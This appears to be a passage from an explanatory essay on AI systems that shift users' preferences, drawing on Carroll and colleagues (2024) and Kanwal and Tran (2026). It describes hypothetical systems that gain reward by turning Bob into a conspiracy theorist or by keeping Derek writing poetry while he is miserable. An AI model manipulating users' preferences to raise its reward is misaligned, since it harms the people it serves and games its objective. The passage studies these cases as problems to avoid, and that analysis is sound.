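Measuring individuals requires the developer to keep a history of each person's opinions or tastes, which is intrusive. Random errors also look like change. If people tick the wrong box 5% of the time on a yes-or-no question, about 9.5% will appear to have switched sides between two surveys even if nobody did. A control group with the same error rate would show how much of the overall apparent change is noise, but not which individuals really changed.

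### Whose preferences should count?

Even with perfect measurements, we would still have to decide which changes to penalize. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of Bob, who doesn't want an AI system to show him conspiracy theories. If it does, he will become a conspiracy theorist and want more. Showing them scores −100 by his original preferences and +100 by his new ones. A system that scores each step by Bob's preferences at the time loses 100 points on the first step and gains 100 on each later one, so converting him gives it a net gain of 100 over three steps.

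They compare eight answers to the question of whose preferences the system should serve:

| Objective | Preferences that count | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time | The person's preferences at each moment | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Final | Their preferences at the end | Ignores their earlier objections |
| Initial | Their preferences at the start | Can prevent legitimate changes of mind |
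| Natural shifts | Those they would have had without the system | Gives up on improving on the natural course |
| Constrained real-time | Current ones, if the system leaves their development unchanged | May allow almost no action |
| Myopic | Current ones, looking one step ahead | Limits ability and can still reward clickbait |
| Privileged | One set that somebody considers correct | Somebody has to choose it |
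| Unambiguous desirability | All those the person could come to have | May allow only inaction |

The 2022 penalty added up three of these: real-time, initial and natural. Combining them may reduce the faults each has alone, but whoever sets the weights is then deciding how much each version of a person counts.

The 2024 paper shows that a system can have reason to change people's preferences even when it serves only their initial ones, which looks like the safest choice. Derek wants above all to be a poet but would hate being one. A system that serves his initial preferences will encourage him to write poetry, change what he wants and then keep him at it while he is miserable. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the system first learns his preferences, it will work to keep him one. Retraining on his latest preferences may not help, because he will ask to stay as he is.

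Unambiguous desirability, the most cautious proposal, allows a policy only if every version of the person would consider it at least as good as inaction. This permits some teaching and therapy, which a strict shift penalty would discourage. But it rules out every action in Bob's case, because the original Bob objects to conspiracy theories and the converted Bob objects to their absence. Carroll and colleagues conclude that developers must either accept this much caution or decide which kinds of influence are legitimate. They are cautiously optimistic about the second option, since people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose wishes change.

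The mathematics doesn't determine that decision. Suppose the system gets Bob to take up exercise, which he dislikes now but will come to love. The numbers could be the same as in the conspiracy example, but many people would welcome this change.

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, question whether there is a neutral baseline. They cite research suggesting that people form preferences partly by interacting with tools, institutions and one another, and argue that any system that structures interaction will shape what its users want. They would judge a change by whether it is coherent, grounded in good evidence, free of manipulation and empowering, and whether the person endorses it on reflection. These criteria distinguish the two Bobs better than the size of the shift does, but they can conflict. Bob the conspiracy theorist may endorse his new beliefs on reflection, and a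 developer who still wanted to count the change as harmful would have to overrule him on the grounds that those beliefs lack good evidence.
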